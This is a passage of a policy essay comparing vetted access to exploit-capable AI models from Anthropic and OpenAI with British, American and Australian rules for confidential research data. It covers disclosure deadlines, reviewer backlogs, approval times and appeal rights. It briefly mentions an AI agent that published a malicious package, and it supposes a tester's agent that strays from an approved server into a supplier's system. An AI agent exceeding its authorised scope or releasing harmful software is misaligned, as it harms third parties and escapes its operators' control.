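With an agent, a check on the final result may also come too late. When Mythos 5 published its malicious package, a reviewer reading the agent's report could not have stopped other systems from installing it. A data centre can safely leave output checks until the end, because running a regression harms nobody.

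One security output resembles a safe statistic. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it finds in open-source software, and for each one it publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the details. Nobody can practically work out the flaw from the hash. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that they match. The hash is harmless and useful as evidence, but a maintainer can't use it to fix the flaw.

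### Choosing the reader and the date

Coordinated disclosure avoids the problem by controlling who receives the information and when, instead of removing the dangerous part. The maintainer can receive the full report, with a suggested patch if there is one, before anyone else does.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* describes how the company controls the release of its findings. A human researcher generally confirms each finding before Anthropic reports it, and Anthropic tries to agree on a pace before sending one project a large number of reports. If the maintainer is making progress as the deadline approaches, Anthropic may allow another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days.

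Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the ordinary deadline from 90 days to 30 for high-severity and critical flaws, and to 45 for the rest. The change applies to flaws reported from 1 January 2027. After a patch comes out, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing the full technical details, down from 45.

Anthropic's reason is that flaws no longer stay secret as long. If one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, and models can also help maintainers write fixes faster. Google's bug-hunting team, Project Zero, will also shorten its disclosure deadline, to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*.

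A data centre has no such deadline, because it can keep an unsafe table inside for ever. Publishing a software flaw puts pressure on a slow vendor and lets users protect themselves, though it also informs attackers. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws had passed its 90-day deadline without publication, and gave their maintainers 30 more days. That was kind to the maintainers, but vendors feel less pressure from a deadline if they expect an extension.

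Limits on who receives the information can also be too strict. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argued that no organisation should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks (Quartz, 2026). If a bank finds a flaw in software that hospitals also use, a contract that stops the bank from warning them leaves the hospitals exposed to any attacker who finds the same flaw.

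### Finished work instead of raw output

Anthropic's managed-service rule is closer to ordinary output checking, because a security firm's staff must review the deliverables before a client receives them, and the client never sees the model's raw output. The online shop might receive a report that describes each weakness and how to repair it but omits the thousands of commands the agent tried.

The rule requires a person to review the model's work before it reaches the client. That reviewer can remove an unnecessary exploit, a false alarm or a supplier's password the agent came across. But the reviewer works for the firm selling the report, whereas a data centre's checker doesn't work for the economist whose results they check. The rule specifies who reviews the work but not what a deliverable may contain. A minimum cell count has no obvious equivalent here, but Anthropic could at least require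 firms to give a reason for including a working exploit.

Anthropic's scanning product also keeps customers from steering the model, but an attacker could still learn where to look from the list of flaws it returns. The product is meant for code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source program into a private folder. An attacker who got a list of the program's flaws that way could ask a less restricted model to write the exploits.

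### More flaws than reviewers

These controls all need people, and the number of flaws is now very large. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Anthropic's own open-source scanning found another 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of the flaws found so far are rated high or critical. The partners' total comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

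No public count shows how many of the 129,000 the partners have disclosed or fixed. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that outsiders can measure only the open-source findings, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly patch flaws in their own software. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high-severity and critical flaws in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, but this doesn't show what happened to the rest.

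For its own open-source findings, Anthropic (2026) publishes the following counts, as of 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 629 |

A candidate may be only a crash or a guess that nobody has checked, so the first row is not a count of real flaws. Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the findings they had received. In May, by Techzine's figures, they had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws, or about one in seven. The later group also includes less serious flaws, so the two aren't quite comparable, but repairs don't seem to be catching up with reports.

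*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is harsher. It found only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger and compared them with all 37,966 candidates. This comparison is unfair to the maintainers, who can't repair flaws nobody has reported to them. It also counts fewer repairs than the 629 on Anthropic's dashboard.

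VulnCheck's figures on duplicates are more worrying. Duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 in early September to 1,670 in early November. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so the timing of updates may explain part of the jump, but the rise fits the company's warning that others are finding the same flaws. VulnCheck also linked 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two, which it takes as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But successful coordinated disclosure would also leave few flaws for attackers to use.

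In June the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). The dashboard and ledger address part of this complaint for open-source software, but not for the partners' much larger total. Anthropic acknowledged in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

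The shortage of reviewers does more harm here than in a data centre, where it delays the researcher's table but leaves the people in the records protected. If Anthropic has too few reviewers, confirmed flaws go unreported while people keep using the software. Anthropic says it has many such flaws.

Findings can be reported faster if they skip the outside check. Of the 5,087 findings reported to maintainers, Anthropic sent 3,225 directly without that check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, launched in October, sends the results of regular scans to open-source projects that apply, also without the outside check. The new disclosure deadlines don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed.

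This moves the checking to the maintainers. VulnCheck reports that cURL's maintainers found that 19 of 34 published scanner reports did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. One project is a small sample, and the firms count a flaw as real even if its maintainer doesn't plan to fix it. Still, volunteers who reject most of the reports they read may stop reading them carefully.

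The managed-service rule has the same weakness. If a firm's agents produce 400 findings overnight, its staff may approve most of them without reviewing them properly.

Software could take over some of this work, as ACRO does for tables. Such software could run each exploit against a sealed copy of the program, set aside those that fail and group reports that describe the same mistake. Reviewers would then have more time to judge how serious a flaw is and who needs to know. But maintainers would still have to check that each patch didn't break anything else, and some have already asked Anthropic to slow down.

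## Approval times and the pace of security work

Researchers who apply for confidential microdata usually wait months. A security team that needs an exploit-capable model during an attack may have a few days to get one, or no time at all. Some maintainers want flaw reports to arrive more slowly, but defenders can't control the pace of attacks.

### How long data access takes

A British researcher has to wait for accreditation, then for project approval, then for the data, and finally for a check of her results. Accreditation can take around three to five weeks, according to Research Data Scotland's *Accredited researcher status introduced for Researcher Access Service applications* (2025). Project approval takes longer. ONS (2026) publishes measured times every quarter, and in the year to September 2026 the median project took 50 working days, or ten weeks, from application to approval.

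| Stage | UK | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting the person | 3 to 5 weeks | 3 to 4 months, after project approval |
| Approving the project | Median 50 working days | Mean 53 days for one agency's data, 129 for several agencies' |
| Preparing the data | Median 17 working days | About 6 weeks for newly supplied files |
| Checking outputs | About 15 working days, in an older newsletter | About 6 weeks |

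The UK output figure comes from *Service updates*, where ONS apologised for the delay. The American figures for people, files and outputs are U.S. Census Bureau planning estimates.

Average times are longer than the medians because a few projects take far longer than the rest. On average, a British project takes 56 working days to approve and another 33 before the data are ready, a total of nearly 18 weeks. Officials are responsible for only part of that time, because the application spends 21 of the 56 days back with the researcher, who may be answering a query or on holiday.

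The American project figures come from the *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026) by NCSES, a federal statistical agency that manages a single online application for confidential data from 16 agencies and units. The agencies have 84 days to review an application for one agency's data and 168 if several must agree, so the 2025 averages were within the limits. These are calendar days, and if they exclude time the application spent with the researcher, the 53-day average is close to the seven weeks that British officials take.

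The bigger difference is the order of the steps. A British researcher can apply for accreditation while officials consider her project, so accreditation may not delay her. An American researcher can't start her background check for Special Sworn Status until the Census Bureau has approved her project, so the check adds three or four months. The University of Utah's *Future RDC Researcher FAQ* notes that the initial check happens only once, so her next project should start sooner.

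These approval times apply only when an agency is accepting and reviewing applications. In 2025 four American agencies paused reviews, postponed applications or withdrew datasets, mostly because they were short of staff. The tax authority's statistics division, which normally accepts applications only in June, postponed its 2025 round. A hiring freeze had already put on hold the projects it approved in 2024.

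The Australian Bureau of Statistics reports the length of its queue instead of an average wait. Its *2025-26 PLIDA Board Annual Report* (2026) counts 91 new projects waiting for assessment, approval or data on 30 June 2026, including 47 on hold until a place became free under an agreement with the universities. Output checks can be much quicker. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's *Clearance process* gives three to five business days for results that follow the rules.

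### How long attackers take

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, estimates that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability in 2025 was minus seven days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch came out. Most attacks may still have come after the patch, because a few flaws that attackers had used secretly for months could pull the average down a long way.

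VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows how much the timing of attacks varies. It compares the date of the earliest evidence of an attack with the date the flaw appeared in the public catalogue, for 495 flaws that the company added to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026.

| First known attack | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23.4% |
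| 1 to 31 days later | 75 | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 156 | 31.5% |
| More than a year later | 148 | 29.9% |

Quick approval helps most with the 75 flaws that attackers first used within a month of publication. For the 116 flaws attacked earliest, a defender who got access on publication day would already be late. For the remaining 304, defenders had at least a month before the first known attack, long enough to complete most of Anthropic's reviews if they run on time. The list leaves out the many flaws that nobody is known to have attacked.

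The share of flaws exploited on or before publication was higher in 2025, at 28.9%. The number of attacks can rise even when this share falls. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found that the number of newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 to 146 in 2025.

Once an intruder is inside a network, responders have even less time. Criminals often specialise, so one group breaks in and passes the access to another, which may lock the victim's files and demand a ransom. Kutscher reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools as it breaks in. A responder who saw the first alert in 2022 might have had most of a working day to act, but 22 seconds is too short even to apply for access to a model.

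However, an investigation lasts much longer than the hand-off. Mandiant found that intruders had typically been inside a network for 14 days before anyone noticed them. Investigators then have to work out what the intruders took, which computers they reached and whether they left a way back in. If access to a model is approved two days into that work, it is late but still useful.

### Anthropic's targets

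Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, but Red Team reviews are running late because of high demand. Specialized Access has no target time, and its reviews take longer than Red Team reviews. The separate approval for client work takes about a week.

In October Anthropic had the same target of seven business days for every application. Separate targets are more realistic, since a hospital that wants to analyse malware needs less checking than a firm that wants to write exploits. But they are still only targets, and if Anthropic published measured times every quarter, as ONS does, a testing firm could tell whether "longer" meant three weeks or three months.

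A team may not get access immediately after approval, because an administrator usually has to assign it first. Customers who use Claude through a cloud provider wait about five more business days for the Mythos models, which is longer than the Defense Access review.

### A flaw disclosed on a Monday

Suppose that on Monday 7 December 2026 a manufacturer announces a flaw in its remote-access gateway, the device hospital staff use to log in from home, and releases a patch the same day. On Thursday criminals begin breaking into hospitals that haven't installed the patch.

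Three hospitals use the gateway. The first already has Defense Access, and the second applies on Monday. The third belongs to an imaginary programme that copies the British data rules and requires approval for every project. The table shows when each could start, with some variations for the second.

| Situation | Access begins |
|---|---|
| Already has Defense Access | Monday 7 December |
| Applies for Defense Access | Wednesday 9 December |
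| Applies for Defense Access, but needs Mythos through a cloud provider | Wednesday 16 December |
| Applies under October's target of seven business days | Wednesday 16 December |
| Applies for Red Team Access | Monday 21 December, or later |
| Needs project approval at the British median speed | Thursday 18 February 2027 |

None of the hospitals needs special access to install the patch. Anthropic's ordinary models can help them patch known problems and sort security alerts. The hospitals need models with reduced safeguards for harder jobs, such as checking whether the flaw works against their own configuration or reverse-engineering an unfamiliar program found on the gateway.

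The first hospital can do this on Monday, with three days to spare, if an administrator has given the people on duty access. Its team tries to exploit the flaw on a spare gateway, confirms that the patch stops it, and searches the logs for anyone who got in before the announcement.

If Anthropic meets its target, the second hospital gets access the day before the attacks begin. A small mistake, such as a mismatch between the names on its documents and its account, could use up that day. If Anthropic turned it down on Wednesday, the hospital would have to wait seven days to reapply.

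The third hospital gets its approval ten weeks after the attacks begin. This comparison is a little unfair to the British system, which also checks ethics and feasibility and may need the consent of several data owners. A hospital testing its own gateway wouldn't need all of those steps. The accreditation panel's part of the process took an average of 1.75 working days in 2025, and at that speed the third hospital could also start on Wednesday.

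The team would run into trouble when the investigation changed direction, which can happen several times in a morning. On Friday it might find that the intruder had copied passwords for a laboratory system that the team's application did not cover. ONS reviews requests to change a project in the same way as new applications, and warns that this may cause delays.

### Approval before the emergency

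The simplest remedy is for people to get approval before they need it. British researchers can do this because ONS accreditation lasts five years and belongs to the person, not the project. The American rule requires a "demonstrated need" before a background check, which limits the number of people with sworn status. That is sensible for confidential records, but it would not work for incident response, because the check would finish months after the need arose.

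Early approval has drawbacks. It creates many accounts that their owners rarely use, and a thief may prefer an account that nobody is watching. People who will never need the model join the queue, so the people who need it now wait longer. The vetting also goes out of date, because members of a team may leave after the company checks it.

Anthropic's larger customers can avoid some of this by leaving the access unassigned. A hospital could get approved in the summer and assign the access to three people when the gateway flaw appears. A thief who stole an analyst's account in October, before the access was assigned, would gain no special access. But an administrator has to be reachable at three in the morning to assign it, and a team that has never used the model will spend part of Monday learning how. Occasional practice exercises would help with both problems.

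Anthropic also lets applicants for the upper tiers use a lower tier they qualify for while it reviews their application. This adds little risk, because the applicant has already met the lower tier's conditions. The second hospital could apply for Red Team Access and still start its malware analysis before 21 December. A testing firm hired to write exploits benefits less, since it would still lack the access it needs. It may lose the contract, but that doesn't leave a hospital open to attack.

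### Sorting out the simple cases

The British panel became faster mainly by giving its members less to review. According to the UK Statistics Authority, the panel handled every project the same way in 2021, and reviews took an average of 19 working days. It has since replaced fixed monthly meetings with online reviews as applications arrive. A "project accreditation tool" also lets the panel's officials approve simpler, low-risk projects themselves. In 2025 they approved 55% of projects this way, in an average of 0.63 working days. A few suitably qualified panel members reviewed the others, in an average of 3.1 working days.

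Researchers will have noticed less of a difference, because the panel's review accounts for only about two days of a ten-week wait. Most of the time goes on the steps around it, including completeness checks, queries and the data owners' decisions, which can take several weeks or more. The panel now plans to make data centres report their turnaround times regularly.

Australia has tried to shorten the data owners' part of the approval process. *The PLIDA Governance Guide*, from the ABS, describes a threshold model in which owners agree in advance what counts as low risk. The ABS then approves projects below that level on their behalf and tells them afterwards. The ABS estimates that this can cut the owners' assessment work by up to 90%, depending on where they set the threshold.

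Officials can judge a data project's risk partly from the datasets it requests. An AI company could instead sort requests by target. A hospital's work on an isolated copy of its own gateway could go ahead automatically, while a test of someone else's live system would wait for a reviewer. This would work only if the company also blocked work on targets not named in the request.

The ABS is also testing a broader form of approval with eight large government projects. Their researchers can answer urgent questions from ministers without asking data owners to approve each change, and can release checked results without the owners' usual two-week review. They still need permission to use datasets outside the original scope. In return, a senior executive must sponsor each project, and nobody can use the data from overseas. The owners give up some control over what the data is used for and rely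 more on trust in the researchers, roughly as AI companies already do with approved security teams.

### Access first, review afterwards

Many hospital record systems have an emergency override. A doctor can open the file of an unconscious patient who isn't normally hers, give a reason and start treatment, and someone checks later whether the reason was genuine.

The government similarly removed the wait for permission to share patient data in England during COVID-19. In March 2020 the Health Secretary issued notices requiring NHS bodies and family doctors to share confidential patient information. The notices relied on regulations from 2002, so the government didn't need a new law. They covered only pandemic work and expired in June 2022. OpenSAFELY, the platform that runs researchers' code on records they can't see, kept its technical controls and published its first findings in May 2020.

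Anthropic's list of review targets has no emergency category. In an emergency, a provider could give an organisation such as a hospital Defense Access for 72 hours, for use only on its own systems, and require a review the following week. A criminal might also claim to be having an emergency, so someone would have to confirm the story, perhaps by ringing the hospital's main number or asking the national cybersecurity agency. The hospital would also have to let the provider keep its prompts so that a reviewer could read them.

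A later review can lead to punishment for misuse but can't undo it, so emergency access is too risky for writing exploits or attacking live systems. Emergency access is easier to justify for malware analysis, where a criminal gains less from a false claim.

A hospital without approval could instead hire a security firm that already has it. Under Anthropic's managed-service rule, the firm's staff would operate the model, so the hospital wouldn't need to apply. This is probably the best emergency route available now, but it costs money, and other hospitals with the same gateway will be trying to hire the same firms.

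Urgent results also need to be released quickly. The Census Bureau offers faster checks to researchers who want to release only whether an effect is positive or negative and whether it is statistically significant. Similarly, the first hospital could tell other hospitals on Monday evening that the flaw is real and that the patch works. It could hold back the exploit it used to confirm this until after a fuller check.

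### Sharing approvals

A researcher loses time when several organisations ask her the same questions. Research Data Scotland began requiring UK accreditation in October 2025 as part of a move to replace several overlapping panels with a single approval route. UK accreditation already works across different data centres, and ONS's *The Project Accreditation Service for the Secure Research Service (PASS)* describes one online service where all their users can apply or renew. The UK Statistics Authority's panel has also discussed piloting a standard project form.

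A shared application form reduces paperwork but doesn't necessarily speed up approval. American researchers already use one application for all 16 agencies and units, yet reviews that required several of them to agree took an average of 129 days in 2025, compared with 115 days since the system opened. Researchers save weeks only if one organisation accepts another's decision.

AI companies could accept each other's slower checks on people and employers. If Anthropic had confirmed in June that a hospital was real and that the applicants worked on its security team, OpenAI could accept that in December and check only the additional requirements of its own programme. At present, approval doesn't even carry over between two Anthropic accounts belonging to the same company.

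Sharing would also spread mistakes, as can happen when other bodies rely on Eurostat's checks. A company that removed a user would have to tell the others within hours, and rival companies may be reluctant to show each other their customer lists. An independent body could keep the register instead, but it would need funding.

### The delay that stays

Much of the waiting comes from how people run these schemes. The British panel, for example, became much faster under the same Act of Parliament. Applicants can also shorten the wait. PHRN's *Costs and Timeframes* (2026), from an Australian health-data network, lists the clarity of the request among the factors in approval times, and specific diagnosis codes help more than a broad description. The American pauses and Anthropic's late Red Team reviews result largely from staff shortages, which money can fix, although training a reviewer to tell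 a good penetration test from a bad one takes time.

Other delays come from the rules themselves. A background check that includes an interview will always take longer than a form, and an independent reviewer needs time to think. People and their employers can be vetted months before an emergency. The purpose of a task is harder to approve early, because on Sunday nobody outside the manufacturer knew that the gateway had a flaw. If a rule requires a new decision for each task, some of the wait will always fall during the attack.

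The wait for approval matters much less for work that people can plan. A power company schedules a test of its control systems weeks or months ahead, and has to find a time when a mistake won't cut off customers' power. It can apply for Specialized Access when it starts looking for a date.

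## Who decides, and what follows a breach

A power company that wants Specialized Access applies to Anthropic, which wrote the criteria, earns money if the applicant uses the model, and can revoke the access. An economist who wants British tax records needs the consent of whoever holds them, but the body that approves her project doesn't sell her anything.

### The British panel

The Digital Economy Act puts the UK Statistics Authority in charge of accrediting researchers, projects and the organisations that host the data, under a code of practice that Parliament approved in July 2018. The Authority's Research Accreditation Panel oversees the process and decides the harder cases.

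In June 2026 the UK Statistics Authority set new terms of reference for the panel. The panel must have an independent chair, at least three people from public bodies that supply data, a representative of the National Statistician (the UK's most senior official statistician), and at least six independent members, who should be senior researchers from different fields and sectors. Members declare their outside interests and stay out of decisions where they have a conflict. A project reviewed by correspondence needs approval from every member assigned to it.

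The panel has some ties to the people who hold the data. The National Statistician appoints the chair, currently Paul Boyle, the vice-chancellor of Swansea University. One independent member, Tricia Dodd, was chief methodology officer at ONS until 2018. Such ties are hard to avoid, because people who understand official records have often worked with them. But a researcher whose project criticised ONS might reasonably want a more independent panel.

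The panel publishes its minutes, along with summaries of the applications it rejects and its reasons, so anyone can at least see how it behaves. The UK Statistics Authority's *Public Registers* lists every accredited researcher and every project, so a journalist who heard that someone was studying hospital records without permission could check in a few minutes.

The scheme is fairly large. In 2025 the UK Statistics Authority reported that the panel had accredited more than 6,200 researchers, 12 processing environments and 1,300 projects in its first five years. The panel accredited more than 240 of those projects in 2025, with part of the year still to go.

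### When the seller decides

OpenAI and Anthropic write the criteria for their programmes, apply them and can change them. To its credit, OpenAI warns that buying its products doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak, since favouring the biggest customers could easily corrupt a vetting scheme. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red, but OpenAI says some may have it "as an exception", without explaining how they got it.

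OpenAI can also make an approval less useful by leaving newer models out of it. A customer with Daybreak Blue gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. There is a good case for this restriction because the newer models are more capable. Still, a team that passed the vetting to get the best tools for defence may find a few months later that its approval no longer covers them.

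OpenAI's participant terms let it suspend or end a customer's access "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. It can also demand more documents or add new conditions. Anthropic reserves the right to "review, narrow, or withdraw a grant".

Some of this power is necessary. If an account starts attacking a hospital, the company should cut it off at once, without waiting for a panel to meet. But a company could use the same clause to remove a firm permanently for criticising it in public. The British rules separate these roles better. If an incident could lead to a researcher losing her accreditation, the panel receives a report and advises the Authority, which makes the decision. That process would be far too slow for stopping an attack, but it would suit deciding whether a suspended user should ever come back.

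### The US government's part

Anthropic reviews each organisation for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government. Members of Project Glasswing are exempt for current models because they already had access. In its October rules, Anthropic doesn't name the government agency or explain whether the agency can veto an applicant.

A government may know things a company doesn't, such as that a respectable-looking security firm is a front for a foreign intelligence service, and it has no sales target to meet. However, it has its own interests. Intelligence agencies sometimes keep software flaws secret so they can use them for spying, and an agency doing that would prefer that fewer people look for flaws.

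The arrangement is also awkward for applicants in other countries. A Danish grid operator that wants to test its own control systems needs a review involving the US government, although the Danish government may know the operator much better. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, in the US and abroad. The US government can also affect the lower tiers, because it can restrict a model itself. According to The Next Web, it had restricted Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's generally available models, by the time OpenAI expanded Daybreak in August.

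### Challenging a refusal

A British researcher whose project is turned down has 28 working days to appeal, but only on the ground that the panel broke its own procedures or that something else went materially wrong with the process. She can't argue that the panel underrated her idea. The people who hear the appeal include the chair of the panel she is appealing against, the chair of the National Statistician's ethics committee and an independent panel member, if possible one who wasn't involved the first time. They meet within 15 working days of the appeal deadline, and she hears the result within 15 working days of their decision. If they decide at that meeting, the whole thing can take

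28 + 15 + 15 = 58 working days

or nearly twelve weeks. The appeal is slow and narrow, but it does exist, and it requires someone to look at the file again.

OpenAI's programme offers individuals less. After a failed identity check, the system may allow another attempt, but OpenAI says its support staff can't override the result. People can also lose access they already had. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user described losing Daybreak Blue on 19 August without changing anything. Another lost it a day after receiving the welcome email.

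These losses may have come from the fault in OpenAI's verification process, after which the affected users had to reapply with no guarantee of regaining access. If the fault had let people through without a proper check, OpenAI was right not to restore everyone automatically. But any honest user cut off halfway through investigating a flaw was harmed by a mistake that was entirely OpenAI's.

Anthropic lets approved users challenge individual blocked requests. In a September email, Anthropic (2026) told one such user that she could fill in a form if the safeguards had stopped legitimate work, and that its staff would review the block. Work such as developing ransomware stays blocked whatever the user's status. The form helps people already in the programme, but an organisation that Anthropic has turned away can only reapply.

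Neither company's help pages offer a review by anyone outside the company or give the number of applications it refuses. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the companies turn away too many small firms or people who work for competitors. A full register on the British model would be unwise, since thieves could use a list of everyone with access to an exploit-capable model to choose which accounts to steal. Publishing detailed reasons for refusal might also help criminals write more convincing applications. The companies could avoid both problems by publishing quarterly totals for each tier, with a few broad reasons for refusal.

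### The argument over Daybreak Blue sessions

A gatekeeper's interests can differ from those of the people it admits. On 30 October, for example, OpenAI emailed members of Daybreak Blue to say that from 29 November it would use their sessions on personal accounts to improve its models.

Those sessions had previously been exempt because individual members have to turn on Advanced Account Security, which automatically switches off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen*). OpenAI now planned to use Daybreak sessions for training even with the setting off. The change did not apply to Business and Enterprise customers or to members' other ChatGPT conversations.

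OpenAI wanted the data to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse, which is a sensible use. The hardest part of filtering is distinguishing penetration testers from attackers, and records of what real testers type are probably the best training material for that. But a tester who has promised to keep her client's secrets can't hand them over for training without breaking that promise. If a model memorised an unpatched flaw, it might later reveal the flaw to someone else.

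Security researchers complained loudly. According to AI Founders' *OpenAI's Daybreak Blue U-Turn Shows the Toggle Was Never Your Contract* (2026), OpenAI first said there would be no separate opt-out, then within hours promised one. As of 4 November, it had still not introduced it. OpenAI also kept the right to use sessions flagged in safety reviews for safety work, whatever the user chose. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, which set out the policy before the change took effect, the ordinary setting would still apply to everything a member did outside a trusted-access session.

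Those affected had the least bargaining power. A bug hunter with no employer is likely to use a personal account, and she can't get the upper tiers either. According to AI Founders, OpenAI was also ending individuals' API access to Daybreak Blue on 20 November, so anyone who used the model from their own software would need a business account.

AI Founders concludes that sensitive work belongs under a business contract, because a company can't rewrite a signed agreement by email. This is good advice, but a contract offers less protection than AI Founders suggests. The participant terms for Daybreak let OpenAI add requirements that a customer must accept to keep access. A large bank could negotiate, or take its business to Anthropic. A small testing firm in the middle of a client's project would probably accept them.

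OpenAI chose who could use the model, stood to gain from what they typed, and set the terms on which it could use what they typed. That is a problem even if its motive was what it said it was. ONS couldn't make researchers give up their unpublished work as a condition of accreditation just by emailing them. It would have to change published criteria, as it tried to do in the autumn with its consultation on delaying publication, and people would have a chance to object first.

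### Taking the decision away from the company

The EU faced a similar conflict of interest with large online platforms, which have a reason to refuse data to researchers who might make them look bad. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, not the platform, chooses the researchers.

A researcher can apply to her own country's coordinator, which makes an initial assessment. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the final decision. For many of the biggest platforms, that country is Ireland. If the deciding coordinator approves her, it sends the platform a formal request for the data.

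The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change, which it can do only if it doesn't have the data or if providing them would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides whether to accept it. The coordinator can also end a researcher's access if she no longer meets the conditions, after giving her a chance to respond to its findings.

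| Scheme | Sets the criteria | Decides who gets access | Can end access |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK research data | Code approved by Parliament | UK Statistics Authority and its panel; data owner can refuse | UK Statistics Authority, with the panel's advice |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | EU law | National coordinator | National coordinator, after hearing the researcher |
| OpenAI Daybreak | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, at its sole discretion |
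| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the US government for Specialized Access | Anthropic |

Copying Article 40 for exploit-capable models would let a regulator order OpenAI to give GPT-6 Cyber to someone OpenAI distrusted. That seems dangerous because the wrong person with an exploit-capable model can attack anyone, whereas a platform that gives data to the wrong researcher harms its own users' privacy. The company also has evidence the regulator lacks, such as the applicant's earlier prompts. If it were overruled, it might feel less responsible for monitoring that person's use of the model.

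A milder version would let the company decide first. An outside body could hear appeals from refused applicants and check a random sample of approvals. The sample matters because a wrongly admitted firm won't complain, and it pays the company every month. Without these checks, the only complaints would come from refused applicants, which would push the company towards letting more people in.

### Crimes and broken contracts

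A British researcher who discloses identifiable information she received under the research powers of the Digital Economy Act commits a crime if she knows the disclosure isn't allowed or doesn't care whether it is. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The penalties are harsher in the United States. Under Title 13, which governs the census, someone with Special Sworn Status who wrongly discloses confidential data faces the same penalties as a Census Bureau employee, up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

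In both countries the disclosure itself is the offence. If an economist tells a friend what a local firm earned last year, prosecutors don't have to show that the friend did anything with the figure.

Trusted-access programmes have no equivalent law. A tester who uses a model to break into a stranger's computer can be prosecuted under computer-crime laws, such as the UK's Computer Misuse Act. But if she lends her laptop to an unapproved friend who uses the model to analyse malware, she has probably only breached a contract.

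Agents widen the gap. Suppose a tester's agent gets from the online shop's server into a supplier's system while she is asleep. Laws against hacking generally require the offender to have known that the access was unauthorised, and she did not know it was happening. OpenAI's rules, however, make users responsible for keeping their work within the approved scope, and they prohibit attacks "in excess of granted authorization" as well as malicious ones. OpenAI could therefore remove her even if prosecutors could not charge her.

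OpenAI also requires customers to indemnify it, meaning they agree to cover certain losses and legal costs. Government bodies that can't lawfully agree to this are exempt. An indemnity gives a testing firm a strong financial reason to supervise its staff. But it protects OpenAI, not the supplier, which never signed anything and would have to pursue its own claim against the firm or OpenAI.

### Punishing the whole organisation

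The realistic punishment for most misuse is loss of access. The UK Statistics Authority can withdraw accreditation from a researcher, her project, or the organisation that runs the secure environment. Withdrawing the organisation's accreditation would stop work for everyone who relied on that environment, including people who had no part in the misuse.

OpenAI's terms also treat the organisation as the customer, so a firm can lose access because of one employee. Customers must tell OpenAI immediately if they know or reasonably suspect that someone has used Daybreak for an unapproved purpose. But a firm that reports a tester's mistake gives OpenAI grounds to cut off the whole team.

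OpenAI could reduce this risk by promising in its terms that a firm that promptly reports an honest mistake won't lose access for that mistake alone. It could still suspend the tester while it investigated. The British training also encourages researchers to admit errors, because an agency can't repair a leak it never hears about. A model provider needs early reports even more, because it may have to warn a network's owner while the intruding agent is still inside.

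### Users in other countries

Criminal penalties work best on people the police can arrest. American data centres restrict Special Sworn Status by residence and affiliation. These rules exclude many good researchers abroad, but they mean an American court can usually reach anyone who takes the oath.

AI companies can't be so strict without giving up much of the benefit, since software flaws affect hospitals everywhere. OpenAI won't approve applicants in regions where Daybreak is unavailable, but the programme still covers many users outside the US.

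If a tester in one of those countries misused a model, prosecutors might need her government to extradite her, and some governments won't extradite their own citizens. A lawsuit for breach of contract could hurt an international security firm with an office in New York, but would recover almost nothing from a freelancer with no savings. The firm might also worry about losing its CREST accreditation or its clients, wherever it was based.

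AI companies can end a user's access equally well everywhere because the model stays on their servers. OpenAI, for example, can cut off a user in Brazil as quickly as one in California. Eurostat has less control because it lets researchers download some files and can't delete them from a university's computers afterwards. But an AI company can't delete an exploit that a user has already saved. It also has to stop her from returning under another name, so the identity check from when she joined becomes more valuable once she has been removed.

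### What a low number of breaches can show

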